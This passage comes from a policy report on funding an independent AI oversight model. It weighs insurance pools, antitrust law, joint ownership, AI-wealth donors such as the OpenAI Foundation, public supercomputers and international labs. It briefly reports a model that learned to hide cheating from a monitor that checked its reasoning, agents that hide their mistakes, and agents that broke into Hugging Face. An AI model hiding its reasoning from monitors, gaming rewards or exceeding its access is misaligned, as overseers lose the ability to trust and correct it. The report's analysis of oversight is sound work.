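1. The law requires each developer to carry $10 billion of cover. Each has a 2% chance a year of an accident that uses all of it, so its expected claims are $200 million a year. Ignoring overheads, that is its premium.
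2. The insurer considers an overseer that would cost $240 million a year and halve the chance of an accident at each developer. Expected claims would fall to $100 million per member.
3. The members split the overseer's cost equally, at $80 million each. The new premium is $100 million + $80 million, or $180 million, which is $20 million less than before.
4. A developer that refuses to pay loses the use of the overseer. Its chance of an accident stays at 2%, so another insurer would charge it $200 million. It cannot go without insurance, because the law forbids it.

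Paying is therefore cheaper than refusing. In the earlier example of free riding, a developer that refused to pay still got the protection that others had paid for. Here most of the benefit to a developer is a lower insurance premium, which the insurer can deny to a developer that doesn't pay.

The arrangement would also make members pay more for being lenient. If a member loosened its threshold and its chance of an accident rose from 1% to 1.5%, its expected claims would rise by $50 million a year, and the insurer could add that amount to the member's premium. The other members would insist on this, since they would otherwise pay for the accidents. American nuclear operators already have a similar financial stake in one another's safety. If the damages from an accident exceed the operator's own insurance, federal law requires every operator to contribute up to roughly $160 million for each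 of its reactors.

With only three members, however, any one of them could make the plan fail by leaving. The other two would then pay $120 million each for the overseer, which would raise their premiums to $220 million, so they would do better to cancel it and go back to paying $200 million. A member that understood this could threaten to leave unless the others paid part of its share. A law could prevent the threat by requiring all frontier developers to join the same insurer.

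Three companies are also too few to spread the risk of a very large accident. One claim of $10 billion would use up almost 17 years of the original premiums. The insurer would need help from other insurers, a government guarantee or the right to demand more money from members after an accident.

Because cover is capped, the insurer would pay only a tenth of the damage from a $100 billion accident, so the premiums would give members no reason to spend money on preventing the rest. Nobody knows whether the annual chance of such an accident is 2% or 0.02%. At 0.02%, expected claims would be $2 million a year for each member, and the same overseer would look like a bad investment.

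### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law bars competitors from agreeing on prices or shutting out rivals, and an overseer owned by three competitors could raise both concerns. Building the overseer together probably carries the least legal risk, because a 1984 law on cooperative research requires US courts to weigh a joint research project's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it outright. Partners that notify the government of the project also limit their potential liability to actual damages, instead of the triple damages antitrust plaintiffs can normally claim.

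Joint safety research can still weaken the pressure on companies to improve safety. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the four main American car makers and their trade association of using a shared research programme on pollution controls to avoid competing over them. Under such an arrangement, no company had to fear that a rival would fit a better device first. The defendants settled without admitting the charge. Three AI developers could likewise agree on a mediocre overseer, and none would then face pressure from a competitor with a good one.

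Agreements about how to use the overseer carry more risk than agreements to build it. Members might want to promise not to release any model that fails the overseer's checks. Such a promise is close to a coordinated pause in development, which an article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, treats as the hardest case for safety cooperation. Hassabis suggested that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Members would also break the law if they used the overseer's records to learn about one another's customers, prices or release dates, so the staff who handled those records would have to work separately from the developers.

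Exclusive access is another danger. ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, raised this concern about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations early use of a powerful model to secure their software. Members of such a group can fix their systems before their rivals, and a court might see this as an agreement to exclude them. The authority could reduce this risk by selling checks to every developer at the same price.

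A supervising agency would have helped here too. In 1963, the Supreme Court held the New York Stock Exchange liable under antitrust law for making its members cut their telephone connections to two Texas firms without giving the firms a hearing. The exchange argued that it was regulating the market, but the SEC had no power to review its decision to cut the firms off. In 1975, the court ruled that the exchange's fixed commissions were exempt from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them. With no agency to review its decisions, the authority would be in the same position as the exchange in 1963.

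Developers say that uncertainty about antitrust law already discourages them from cooperating. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in late 2024, and Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers for the lack of cooperation. The department's acting antitrust chief warned companies against unlawful collaboration and information sharing in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such fears may prevent even clearly beneficial cooperation.

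The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a think tank that usually opposes regulation, urged them to include safe harbours (types of cooperation the agencies promise not to challenge) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The U.S. Senate's July bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), includes software, hardware, data and staff in the "assistance" that companies might give one another. That list covers most of what a shared training run needs. Whether an overseer qualified would depend on how broadly the final law defined a security purpose.

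### Whether the members could own an overseer

These three companies could easily afford the overseer. If they split the cost equally, the cheapest one trained from scratch would cost each of them $267 million per version, less than 1% of what Anthropic spends on computing in a year. Each member should pay running costs in proportion to its use, since a developer whose agents do twice as much work needs twice as many checks. But a fee for each check would tempt members to send fewer actions to the overseer, so the contract would have to fix the share of each member's output that the overseer reads.

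One member could make the project much cheaper by donating its newest base model for further training. The bill would fall to between $47 million and $370 million per version, or at most $123 million per member. But the donor would have to entrust its most valuable secret to a body that its rivals help govern. The overseer might also share the blind spots of the donor's models, and so be worst at checking the donor's own agents. The members could take turns donating, but the body would then have to start again with an unfamiliar model each time.

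Control of the model's parameters, or weights, would cause more trouble. A member with its own copy could secretly change the threshold. It could also use the overseer's verdicts to train its agents. Researchers at OpenAI tested a similar kind of training in 2025 by penalising a model whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The model learned to cheat without revealing it in that reasoning.

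The authority could instead keep the only copy and run every check in its own data centre. It would then control the threshold but have to handle all three companies' traffic and their customers' secrets. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every developer's unreleased models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Holding the overseer's weights would make the authority an even more attractive target.

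A compromise would be to run encrypted copies of the model on protected chips inside each member's data centres. The authority would hold the keys, approve each new version and set the threshold. Members' data would not leave their buildings. Some current AI chips can run a model while keeping its weights encrypted from the machine's owner. An owner with physical control of the chips might still bypass this protection, so the authority would need the right to inspect them.

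A member is most likely to leave just after the overseer has blocked something valuable. If one of three members left before a training run, each remaining member's share would rise from $267 million to $400 million. The members could prevent this by depositing the full cost before the run began, but that would pay for only one version, and the next would probably cost twice as much. Requiring members to give a year's notice and publish their reasons would at least make a sudden exit embarrassing.

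If the body cut off a member that left, that member's agents would run without the overseer and the public would bear the risk. It would be better to let former members keep buying checks at the normal price but take away their votes on the threshold. This would make leaving easier, but a developer that stopped paying for the training and kept using the overseer would do less harm than one that abandoned both.

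Meta poses the opposite problem because it may never join. 李 reports that the authority's first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers, though later rounds could include them if their models became capable enough. Without a law, the authority could only invite them. Meanwhile, its members alone would bear the cost and the delays, and every customer they lost to a faster, unchecked agent would give them a reason to loosen the threshold. The members could not lawfully agree to boycott businesses that used Meta's agents.

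Some smaller companies see the plan as a way to keep them out. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write the rules. Cohere might even use another organization's overseer, since LawZero has named Cohere as a possible customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also publicly opposed new AI regulation, yet Nvidia gave LawZero computing power in the same month Hassabis published his essay.

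The three companies could therefore pay an outside organisation to train the overseer and sell checks to every developer on equal terms. Meta and Cohere could then buy checks without joining a body that their competitors control. The founders would lose their say over the threshold, and might refuse to pay as a result.

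## The OpenAI Foundation and other donors with AI wealth

A charity could pay for an overseer without asking for a say over its threshold. But most of the donors rich enough to fund a frontier-scale model got their money from AI companies. The richest is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. Its assets were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The cheapest overseer trained from scratch would cost about $800 million, less than 0.5% of those assets.

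### What the foundation owns and controls

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. In October 2025 it finished turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The OpenAI Foundation kept control, and Microsoft held 27% of the shares (Fortune (2025)). The foundation's stake was about 26%. At the end of 2025 the foundation held $140.2 billion of equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, up from about $14 million on hand at the start of the year. OpenAI says the foundation will receive more equity when the company's value reaches a set milestone.

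The foundation controls the company through its power to appoint and remove directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can also halt the release of a model, according to Longterm Wiki. Delaware's attorney general, who could have opposed the restructuring, obtained a promise that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security.

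The OpenAI Foundation could appoint directors who would let an overseer see every action OpenAI's agents propose and would stop the agents when the overseer objected. No other donor has comparable powers. METR has to negotiate for access to a developer's systems, and LawZero would have to as well. But the foundation has no such powers over other developers, and Google and Anthropic would probably hesitate to send their customers' work to an overseer funded by their competitor's owner.

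### Where the money has gone

The OpenAI Foundation gave away $7.6 million in 2024 and about $41 million in 2025, according to Almeida's *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, says the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and has already paid out several hundred million dollars of it.

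The foundation's work closest to oversight is its AI resilience programme. In early June, Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants under the programme, which has four parts: preventing engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba gave no breakdown, but an equal split would leave about $33 million for model safety, slightly more than the highest cost estimate for one small specialised monitor.

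The foundation announced similar or larger sums for other causes in 2026. *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* (Siddarth and Zaremba, 2026) announces an initial commitment of $250 million for work on jobs and incomes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes grants for scientific datasets, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 local non-profits that share $50 million.

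| Programme | Announced in 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and incomes | May | $250 million |
| AI resilience, including model safety | June | More than $130 million |
| Public data for health | September | More than $125 million |
| First life sciences grants | April | $100 million |
| Community non-profits | October | $50 million |

The OpenAI Foundation could afford to give far more. It has committed $25 billion over the long term to AI resilience and curing diseases, and $1 billion a year is only 0.6% of its assets. Because it is legally a public charity, it is exempt from the US rule that private foundations pay out roughly 5% of their assets a year. For the foundation, 5% would be $8.4 billion, more than the highest estimate for training one overseer from scratch ($7.4 billion).

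The OpenAI Foundation has begun to consider giving computing power as well as money. Its job advertisement for a *Program Officer, AI Resources* describes a team that may buy or rent computing for the organisations the foundation funds. That could spare an overseer's makers the high prices of short contracts. The same team will manage the foundation's relationship with OpenAI and obtain access to OpenAI's models. An overseer that ran on computing arranged through OpenAI would depend on the company for computing as well as income.

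### A 10% fall in OpenAI's value

Suppose an overseer found that OpenAI's agents often hid their mistakes, and OpenAI's value fell by 10% when the finding became public. If the foundation's rights to shares lost value at the same rate as its equity, its loss would be:

$167 billion × 0.10 = $16.7 billion

That is 21 times the cost of the cheapest overseer trained from scratch and more than twice the cost of the most expensive. A fall of 0.5% would lose the foundation as much as the cheapest overseer cost. The true figures are probably higher, because OpenAI's value has risen since the end of 2025.

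If the foundation saw even a 5% chance of such a finding, its expected loss would be $835 million, which would double the effective price of the overseer.

But the foundation would also lose money if OpenAI's agents caused a disaster. If an overseer cut the yearly chance of an accident that halved OpenAI's value from 2% to 1%, it would save the foundation an expected $835 million a year. The foundation's shares therefore give it a good reason to pay for an overseer that quietly blocks dangerous actions, but also to dislike one that publishes what it finds. Only its mission gives it a reason to count the harm to people outside the company.

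### Whether the foundation could accept the loss

After a 10% fall, the foundation would still have about $150 billion, enough to keep giving $1 billion a year for 150 years. Nobody's salary or pension depends on the $16.7 billion it would lose. The loss would reduce what the foundation could give away in the distant future, whereas an ordinary shareholder who lost that much would have less to spend on himself.

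It also has a legal duty, which an ordinary shareholder lacks, to pursue its mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most human work) benefits all of humanity. Directors who suppressed an overseer's findings to protect the share price would be acting against that mission, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California could take them to court.

The duty is much better at preventing the foundation from suppressing an overseer than at making it fund one. The mission is so broad that the foundation can satisfy it by funding Alzheimer's research, and a court is unlikely to order it to pay for an overseer instead.

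Outsiders can at least examine the safeguards. They can read the foundation's tax filings, ask how often the safety committee has delayed a release, and count the directors who also sit on the company's board. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors sat on both boards. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asked in the Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the organization was a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". OpenAI had subpoenaed some of its non-profit critics during litigation over the restructuring.

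Some later appointments are encouraging. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a well-known safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. He could judge an overseer's technical merits for himself. But Wojciech Zaremba, who heads the resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI and worked there for more than a decade before moving to the foundation in March, as Sources reports.

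The foundation could plausibly pay for the training run, provided it has no say over the threshold or what the overseer's makers publish. The safeguards are too new, and the boards have overlapped too much, for anyone to rely on its restraint alone.

### Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences

Before the OpenAI Foundation began to spend, the largest donor to AI safety was Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It makes grants mainly on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It gave Redwood Research $36 million in one grant, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That funding came years before OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

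In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a non-profit vehicle, so they would not profit from it personally. Anthropic's value has risen more than twentyfold since early 2025. If the vehicle has kept its shares, they could be worth around $10 billion, and Coefficient Giving's future budget may depend heavily on a company that its grantees assess.

Schmidt Sciences, founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, is a smaller funder of AI safety. In early 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 research projects. OpenAI offered the researchers access to its models, and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offered computing power. Schmidt's fortune comes mostly from Google, which also develops frontier models. But Google's parent company earns much of its money from advertising, so a damaging finding about AI agents would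 hurt it less than OpenAI or Anthropic.

One widely cited estimate puts all philanthropic spending on AI safety in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million. Open Philanthropy gave about $64 million of this, or roughly half. The final training run for the smallest frontier-scale overseer would cost $155 million, so all these donors together could not have paid for it, even if they had funded nothing else. Their combined giving would have covered about 15% of the cheapest overseer's full cost.

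The total has grown since 2024. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants alone match that year's figure, though part of that money is for biology and young people. Even if donors gave four times the 2024 total in 2026, about $500 million, they couldn't cover the cost of training one overseer from scratch. They could comfortably afford to adapt an open-weight model, but only by cutting most of the research and evaluation they already support.

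### Anthropic's shares

A much larger sum may come from Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. In October, it promised 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the listing price, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The seven co-founders have also pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). About half of the staff take part in a donation-matching scheme, and Anthropic gave three shares for each one that early employees donated (Olson, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, 2026).

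Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledge is voluntary and can be revoked (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The value of all the promises also rises and falls with the share price.

Anthropic's public benefit fund has weaker safeguards than the OpenAI Foundation. It is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University points out in eNCA's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) that a private foundation would have to make minimum yearly payments and file public tax returns, whereas Anthropic controls the fund's decisions and chooses what to disclose. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its shares for politics.

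The fund also gains more than an ordinary shareholder when Anthropic grows, because the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the value rose by half, the fund would own 7% of a company worth $2.25 trillion, or $158 billion, and its assets would have risen by 110%. An overseer's finding that kept Anthropic just below the next 50% threshold could cost the fund tens of billions of dollars.

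An oversight-only model may not be eligible for Anthropic's fund. Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company because it has commercial value, and that the fund is for other kinds of giving, such as help for workers who lose their jobs. Anthropic's founders and employees are more promising donors, since many have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI safety as a leading cause.

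Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe similarly estimated at least $37 billion. If Berger is right, 2% of the new money would pay for the cheapest frontier-scale overseer in the first year. With costs doubling each year, an overseer in the fourth year would take 16%.

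### What donors do well and badly

Donors can decide quickly. The OpenAI Foundation approved $1 billion of grants in eight months, while the US audit regulator needed ten months to get one year's budget approved. Donors can also back an idea before anyone knows whether it works. Private donors, including Coefficient Giving, supported LawZero more than a year before Canada and Germany promised it money. Donors also don't need a commercial return, which oversight models may never produce.

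These donors can move quickly because they have few people to persuade, but this is also their main weakness. When one organisation supplies half of a field's money, its staff's opinions about which research is worthwhile affect everyone else's work. Wolfolds warns that non-profits tend to change their programmes to suit the available funding. A team that wanted to build an overseer unlike the one a large donor favoured might find no other funder.

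Donors can also stop giving at any time, sometimes because they have no choice. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX funded the Future Fund, a charity that had promised about $160 million by September 2022, some of it for AI safety. FTX went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned, and many of the organisations they had promised to support never received the rest of their money. A developer that lost its donor this way while training an overseer could be left with a half-finished training run.

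Bad news about AI could reduce the fortunes of donors with AI wealth just when an overseer is most useful. Stan argues that outside scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies under scrutiny. A serious accident, for example, might halve the price of AI shares and cut donations in the same month that the public wanted better oversight.

### Making the money less dependent

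The simplest precaution is for donors to sell their shares and give the cash. If the OpenAI Foundation gave LawZero $800 million of OpenAI shares, LawZero would take on the foundation's conflict of interest. A 40% fall in the share price would also shrink the grant to $480 million, perhaps halfway through training. Donors should sell on a schedule fixed in advance, or people might suspect them of selling because they had seen a bad finding before the public did.

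Large foundations have gradually sold off large holdings in a single company before. The Ford Foundation, which once owned most of the Ford Motor Company, began selling its shares to the public in 1956 and sold the last of them in 1974. But selling early can mean missing later gains. The Lilly Endowment kept most of its money in the drug company Eli Lilly and became one of the richest foundations in the United States when sales of weight-loss drugs soared.

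An endowment goes further, because the recipient gets the capital and spends the returns. It would not suit frontier-scale training, because the cost of a new overseer may double every year. At a spending rate of 4% a year, $20 billion would provide $800 million a year indefinitely. The table assumes the endowment earns 5% a year and pays for each new overseer at the start of the year. All figures are in billions of dollars.

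| Year | Endowment before payment | Cost of new version | Left after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 18.6 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 3.2 | 16.3 |
| 4 | 17.1 | 6.4 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.8 | Not enough |

AI shares would keep up with the cost of training better than ordinary investments, since both the shares and the cost rise when the industry grows. That is a reason not to sell them all, but a broad mix of technology shares would keep up about as well without tying the overseer to one developer.

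An endowment is far better suited to funding the team that builds and tests the overseer than to funding the computing. A team that spends $100 million a year on staff, data and security would need an endowment of $2.5 billion. The OpenAI Foundation could raise that by selling less than 2% of its equity, which would reduce its stake from 26% to about 25.5%. It could keep control because its power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares. With an endowment, the team could publish an unwelcome finding without worrying about next year's salaries, even if it still had to look for computing.

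The donor must also be unable to take the money back. In an irrevocable trust, the donor hands the assets to trustees, who must use them for the stated purpose. Andrew Carnegie put what remained of his steel fortune into a trust that has made grants for more than a century. He had sold his company for bonds instead of shares ten years before he founded the trust, so its income depended much less on the success of the steel business.

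Anthropic's founders could turn part of their revocable pledge into such a trust. One percent of the $112 billion would be $1.1 billion, enough to pay for the first overseer. The trust deed could require the trustees to sell the shares within two years, forbid anyone with a stake in a developer from serving as a trustee, and let the trustees replace the overseer's makers only for poor accuracy. It should also let the trustees change the method, because a trust restricted to Scientist AI couldn't fund a better design if somebody found one.

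Several donors could instead share the cost, with a limit on how much each may give. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, is a small example. OpenAI gave it $7.5 million (Business Today (2026)), and the institute chooses the projects. Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports a total of more than £27 million for research including 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI's share is about a fifth, above the usual warning level of 10% or 15%, but OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection.

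The limit on each donor should also apply to the total that comes from any one company's shares. If Anthropic's fund, its founders, its staff and Coefficient Giving each supplied 10% of an overseer's income, none of them would break a 15% limit, yet much of that 40% could disappear if Anthropic's share price collapsed.

With that rule and a 15% limit, an $800 million overseer would need at least seven separate sources of about $114 million each. Four obvious ones are OpenAI shares, Anthropic shares, and the older fortunes from Facebook and from Google. The other three would have to be governments, insurers or donors whose wealth has little to do with AI.

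## Public models and public computers

Some governments already own supercomputers, so they could give the developers of an oversight model computing time as well as money. A public team in Switzerland has trained a general-purpose model on one, using about a fifteenth of the computing that the smallest frontier run needs. Bigger public machines exist, but most serve many research projects at once, and their access rules rarely allow one project to use the whole machine for months.

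### Apertus

Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the Apertus models in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The team published the training code, data scripts and intermediate versions along with the final parameters. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes two sizes of model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. The team excluded web pages whose owners had asked AI crawlers to stay away, even if the copy was made before the request.

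The usual rule of thumb gives the training total for the larger model:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 15 trillion tokens = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Hernández-Cano and colleagues' own estimate is slightly higher, at 6.74 × 10^24 operations, because the rule of thumb leaves out some operations. A frontier run of 10^26 operations is about 15 times as large, and one of 10^27 is about 150 times as large.

The team trained Apertus on Alps, a CSCS computer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. The main run took around 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 chips at a time, which implies utilisation of about 32%. That is near the top of the range Denain and Wu assume for commercial developers' ordinary training, so a public laboratory can apparently run its chips about as efficiently as a company.

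The team paid no rent for the chips. At the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, 6 million GPU-hours would have cost about $16 million. The electricity alone cost more than a million Swiss francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. The journalist François Pilet, a critic of the project, puts its total cost at ten million francs. Herzog (2025), in *Apertus*, quotes him calling the result a "modern art performance".

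EPFL's *Apertus* reports using more than 10 million GPU-hours on Alps for this and other models. The main run took 6 million of them, or at most 60%, compared with 22.6% of research computing at MiniMax. This supports the idea that a team following the frontier can use less computing on experiments, although the 6 million hours exclude failures and downtime.

Public supercomputers usually run many separate scientific jobs, so CSCS had to adapt Alps to run one job for months. Its engineers traced erratic speeds to slow file storage and a fault in the chips' driver software, and patched an operating-system bug that crashed machines. Some part still failed every few hours, so the software saved its progress every 250 steps. The centre also reserved a section of the computer with spare machines and raised the time limit on each job to 48 hours. An oversight project would need the same special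 treatment from whoever ran its computer.

Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. According to CSCS (2026), it accepts images and audio and reasons better than the first version, but adds to that version instead of replacing it. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) confirms that the two sizes are unchanged. Version 2.0 is due in 2027. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies".

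In *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, says the first version was already around two years behind the best American models at its launch. A colleague considers version 1.5 good at translation but weaker than other open-weight models at multi-step tasks. An overseer has to judge that kind of work, so a team adapting an open-weight model would probably start from a Chinese one instead.

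One advantage of starting from Apertus is that outsiders can search its training data for anything that might have taught it to ignore certain harms, which they cannot do with most open-weight models. The finished overseer would have to stay secret, though.

Other governments have supported models with more parameters than Apertus. SK Telecom, which is part of a South Korean government programme for national models, released the 519-billion-parameter A.X K1 in early 2026. The model uses only 33 billion parameters for each token and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so training took roughly 2 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the Apertus total. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute used about 3.8 × 10^24 operations to train Falcon 180B, released in 2023.

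### How long a public computer would need

At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours on chips like those in Alps, or 31 million on Nvidia's newer B300s. The table shows how long each of four computers would take if it did nothing else. It assumes that the gigafactory, which is still a plan, would use B300s.

| Computer | Chips | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
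| Isambard-AI, Bristol | 5,448 | 18 months |
| Alps, Lugano | 10,752 | 9 months |
| JUPITER, Jülich (Germany) | About 24,000 | 4 months |
| European AI gigafactory | About 100,000 | 13 days |

These times are optimistic. Hernández-Cano and colleagues consider 90 days on 4,096 chips realistic for training Apertus. At that pace, a run of 10^26 operations would take more than three and a half years.

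Britain's Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource, a national service that also includes computers at Cambridge. The first phase cost £300 million, and the government has promised £1 billion to expand British computing capacity twenty-fold in five years, according to *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025). A computer 20 times the size of Isambard-AI could finish the run in about four weeks.

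The access rules are a tighter limit than the number of chips. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists three routes:

- Researchers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months.
- Small and medium-sized organisations can get up to 20,000 for the same period.
- Projects in scientific fields such as nuclear fusion and medical research can get 50,000 to 1.4 million over six or twelve months.

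The largest award would supply 2% of a run of 10^26 operations. It would not be enough for even the least compute-intensive adaptation of an open-weight model, which needs about 2.8 million GPU-hours if the training is mostly reinforcement learning. It could be enough for the final run of a small specialised monitor, which needs 70,000 to 700,000 GPU-hours, but an oversight project might not easily fit the list of scientific fields. Projects must also take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. A model that checks American companies' agents for customers worldwide would only partly meet the second condition.

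The United States has no single public computer for AI research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, pooling time on government supercomputers with donations from companies. Researchers and teachers based in the United States can apply, and the first call favoured work on safe and trustworthy AI. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion on the resource over six years. The NSF asked for $30 million for the pilot in 2025, and later offered up to $35 million over five years for a centre to operate the permanent version. By the end of 2025, Congress had not passed a bill to establish the resource.

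Nvidia's donation to the pilot included $24 million of cloud computing, which would pay for about an eighth of a training run of 10^26 operations at the H100 price. OpenAI and Anthropic also contributed. An oversight model trained on this resource could therefore depend on developers' gifts even though the government ran the programme.

CalCompute, California's planned public computing cluster, does not exist yet. The state's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, creates a group to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only if legislators appropriate money for it, and they would have to fund the chips separately. The cluster's stated aims include safe and equitable AI, which would suit an oversight project far better than Britain's list of scientific fields does.

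Europe's JUPITER, which opened in September 2025, is the largest working machine in the table. The European Union and German governments paid about €500 million for it. Each of the gigafactories would have about four times as many chips. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four of them. In April it raised the number to as many as five, and by June it had received 76 expressions of interest. Public money would cover at most about a third of the capital cost. Private investors would pay the rest and expect to sell computing time, so an overseer's makers might have to compete with developers for that time at market prices.

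None of these arrangements would suit an overseer once it was in use. A research award ends after some months and a job on a shared computer waits in a queue, but a guardrail has to answer within seconds at any hour. CSCS now runs a service that answers Swiss academics' requests with Apertus 1.5, so a public centre can provide a similar service. But checking a tenth of one large developer's output with a frontier-scale overseer would cost about $800 million a year, which is more than JUPITER cost to build.

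### The Alignment Project

Governments more often pay for AI safety through research grants. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and later contributions brought the total to £27 million. The funders listed in the institute's *The Alignment Project* are public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities such as Schmidt Sciences, and the companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. The Canadian research organisation CIFAR committed $1 million, and four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year each, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

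The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications for the grants from 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and 60 received funding. LawZero won a grant for its Scientist AI, and the other projects range from the economics of incentives to more predictable training methods.

Awards range from £50,000 to £1 million and average about £450,000. At $1.34 to the pound, the largest award would rent B300 chips for about 8.6 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of a run of 10^26. The whole £27 million would buy less than a quarter of the run. The institute can add cloud computing and help from its own researchers, but paying for a single final run would take about 116 of the largest awards.

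A programme of this kind is designed to support many ideas. Sixty teams can each try a different approach, and the failure of any one costs little. This is a good way to learn how to build an overseer, or what a cheap monitor should look for. Spending all the money on one training run would defeat the purpose, because reviewers would have to commit the whole budget to a method that nobody had tested at scale.

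Grant programmes are also easy to interrupt. When the institute announced the awards, it promised to open the next round that summer. It now says on the project's page that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A research group can usually survive a gap between grants by teaching or applying elsewhere, but a team that needs a new overseer every year could not.

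### A shared international laboratory

An international laboratory could stop governments from free riding on one another's oversight models by dividing the cost among them under a treaty. Such proposals are often called "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva.

CERN's 25 member countries contribute in proportion to national income, and its budget is roughly CHF 1.3 billion a year. At an assumed rate of $1.25 to the franc, that is about $1.6 billion, the same as the lowest annual budget for a frontier-scale overseer that reads 10% of one developer's output. These countries have therefore shown that they can keep jointly funding a project of this size even when it has little commercial return.

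But CERN's costs do not double every year. Its members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and it started in 2008. An AI laboratory would be useless if it took 14 years to build its first overseer, so it would have to rent computing power or take over an existing public computer.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed blueprint in January 2025 for a European-led laboratory that would build trustworthy general-purpose models. It estimated the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years. An overseer would be at most one part of the laboratory's work, but even a quarter of that budget would cover the cheapest frontier-scale overseer for about the first two years. Actual spending has been much lower. The European Commission's pilot of a shared AI research organisation, RAISE, began in November 2025 with €107 million.

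Lewis Ho and colleagues proposed something closer to an oversight-only model in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). Their "AI Safety Project" would bring together leading researchers and large amounts of computing to work only on safety. They worried that the project might take safety researchers away from the developers that most needed them, and that developers might refuse to share their models. A treaty could oblige governments to require access, but the developers' home governments would have to sign it.

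In another 2023 paper, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Such a monopoly would remove the commercial pressure to loosen an overseer's threshold, but it would also put the agents and their overseer under the same management, so the consortium would still need an outside check.

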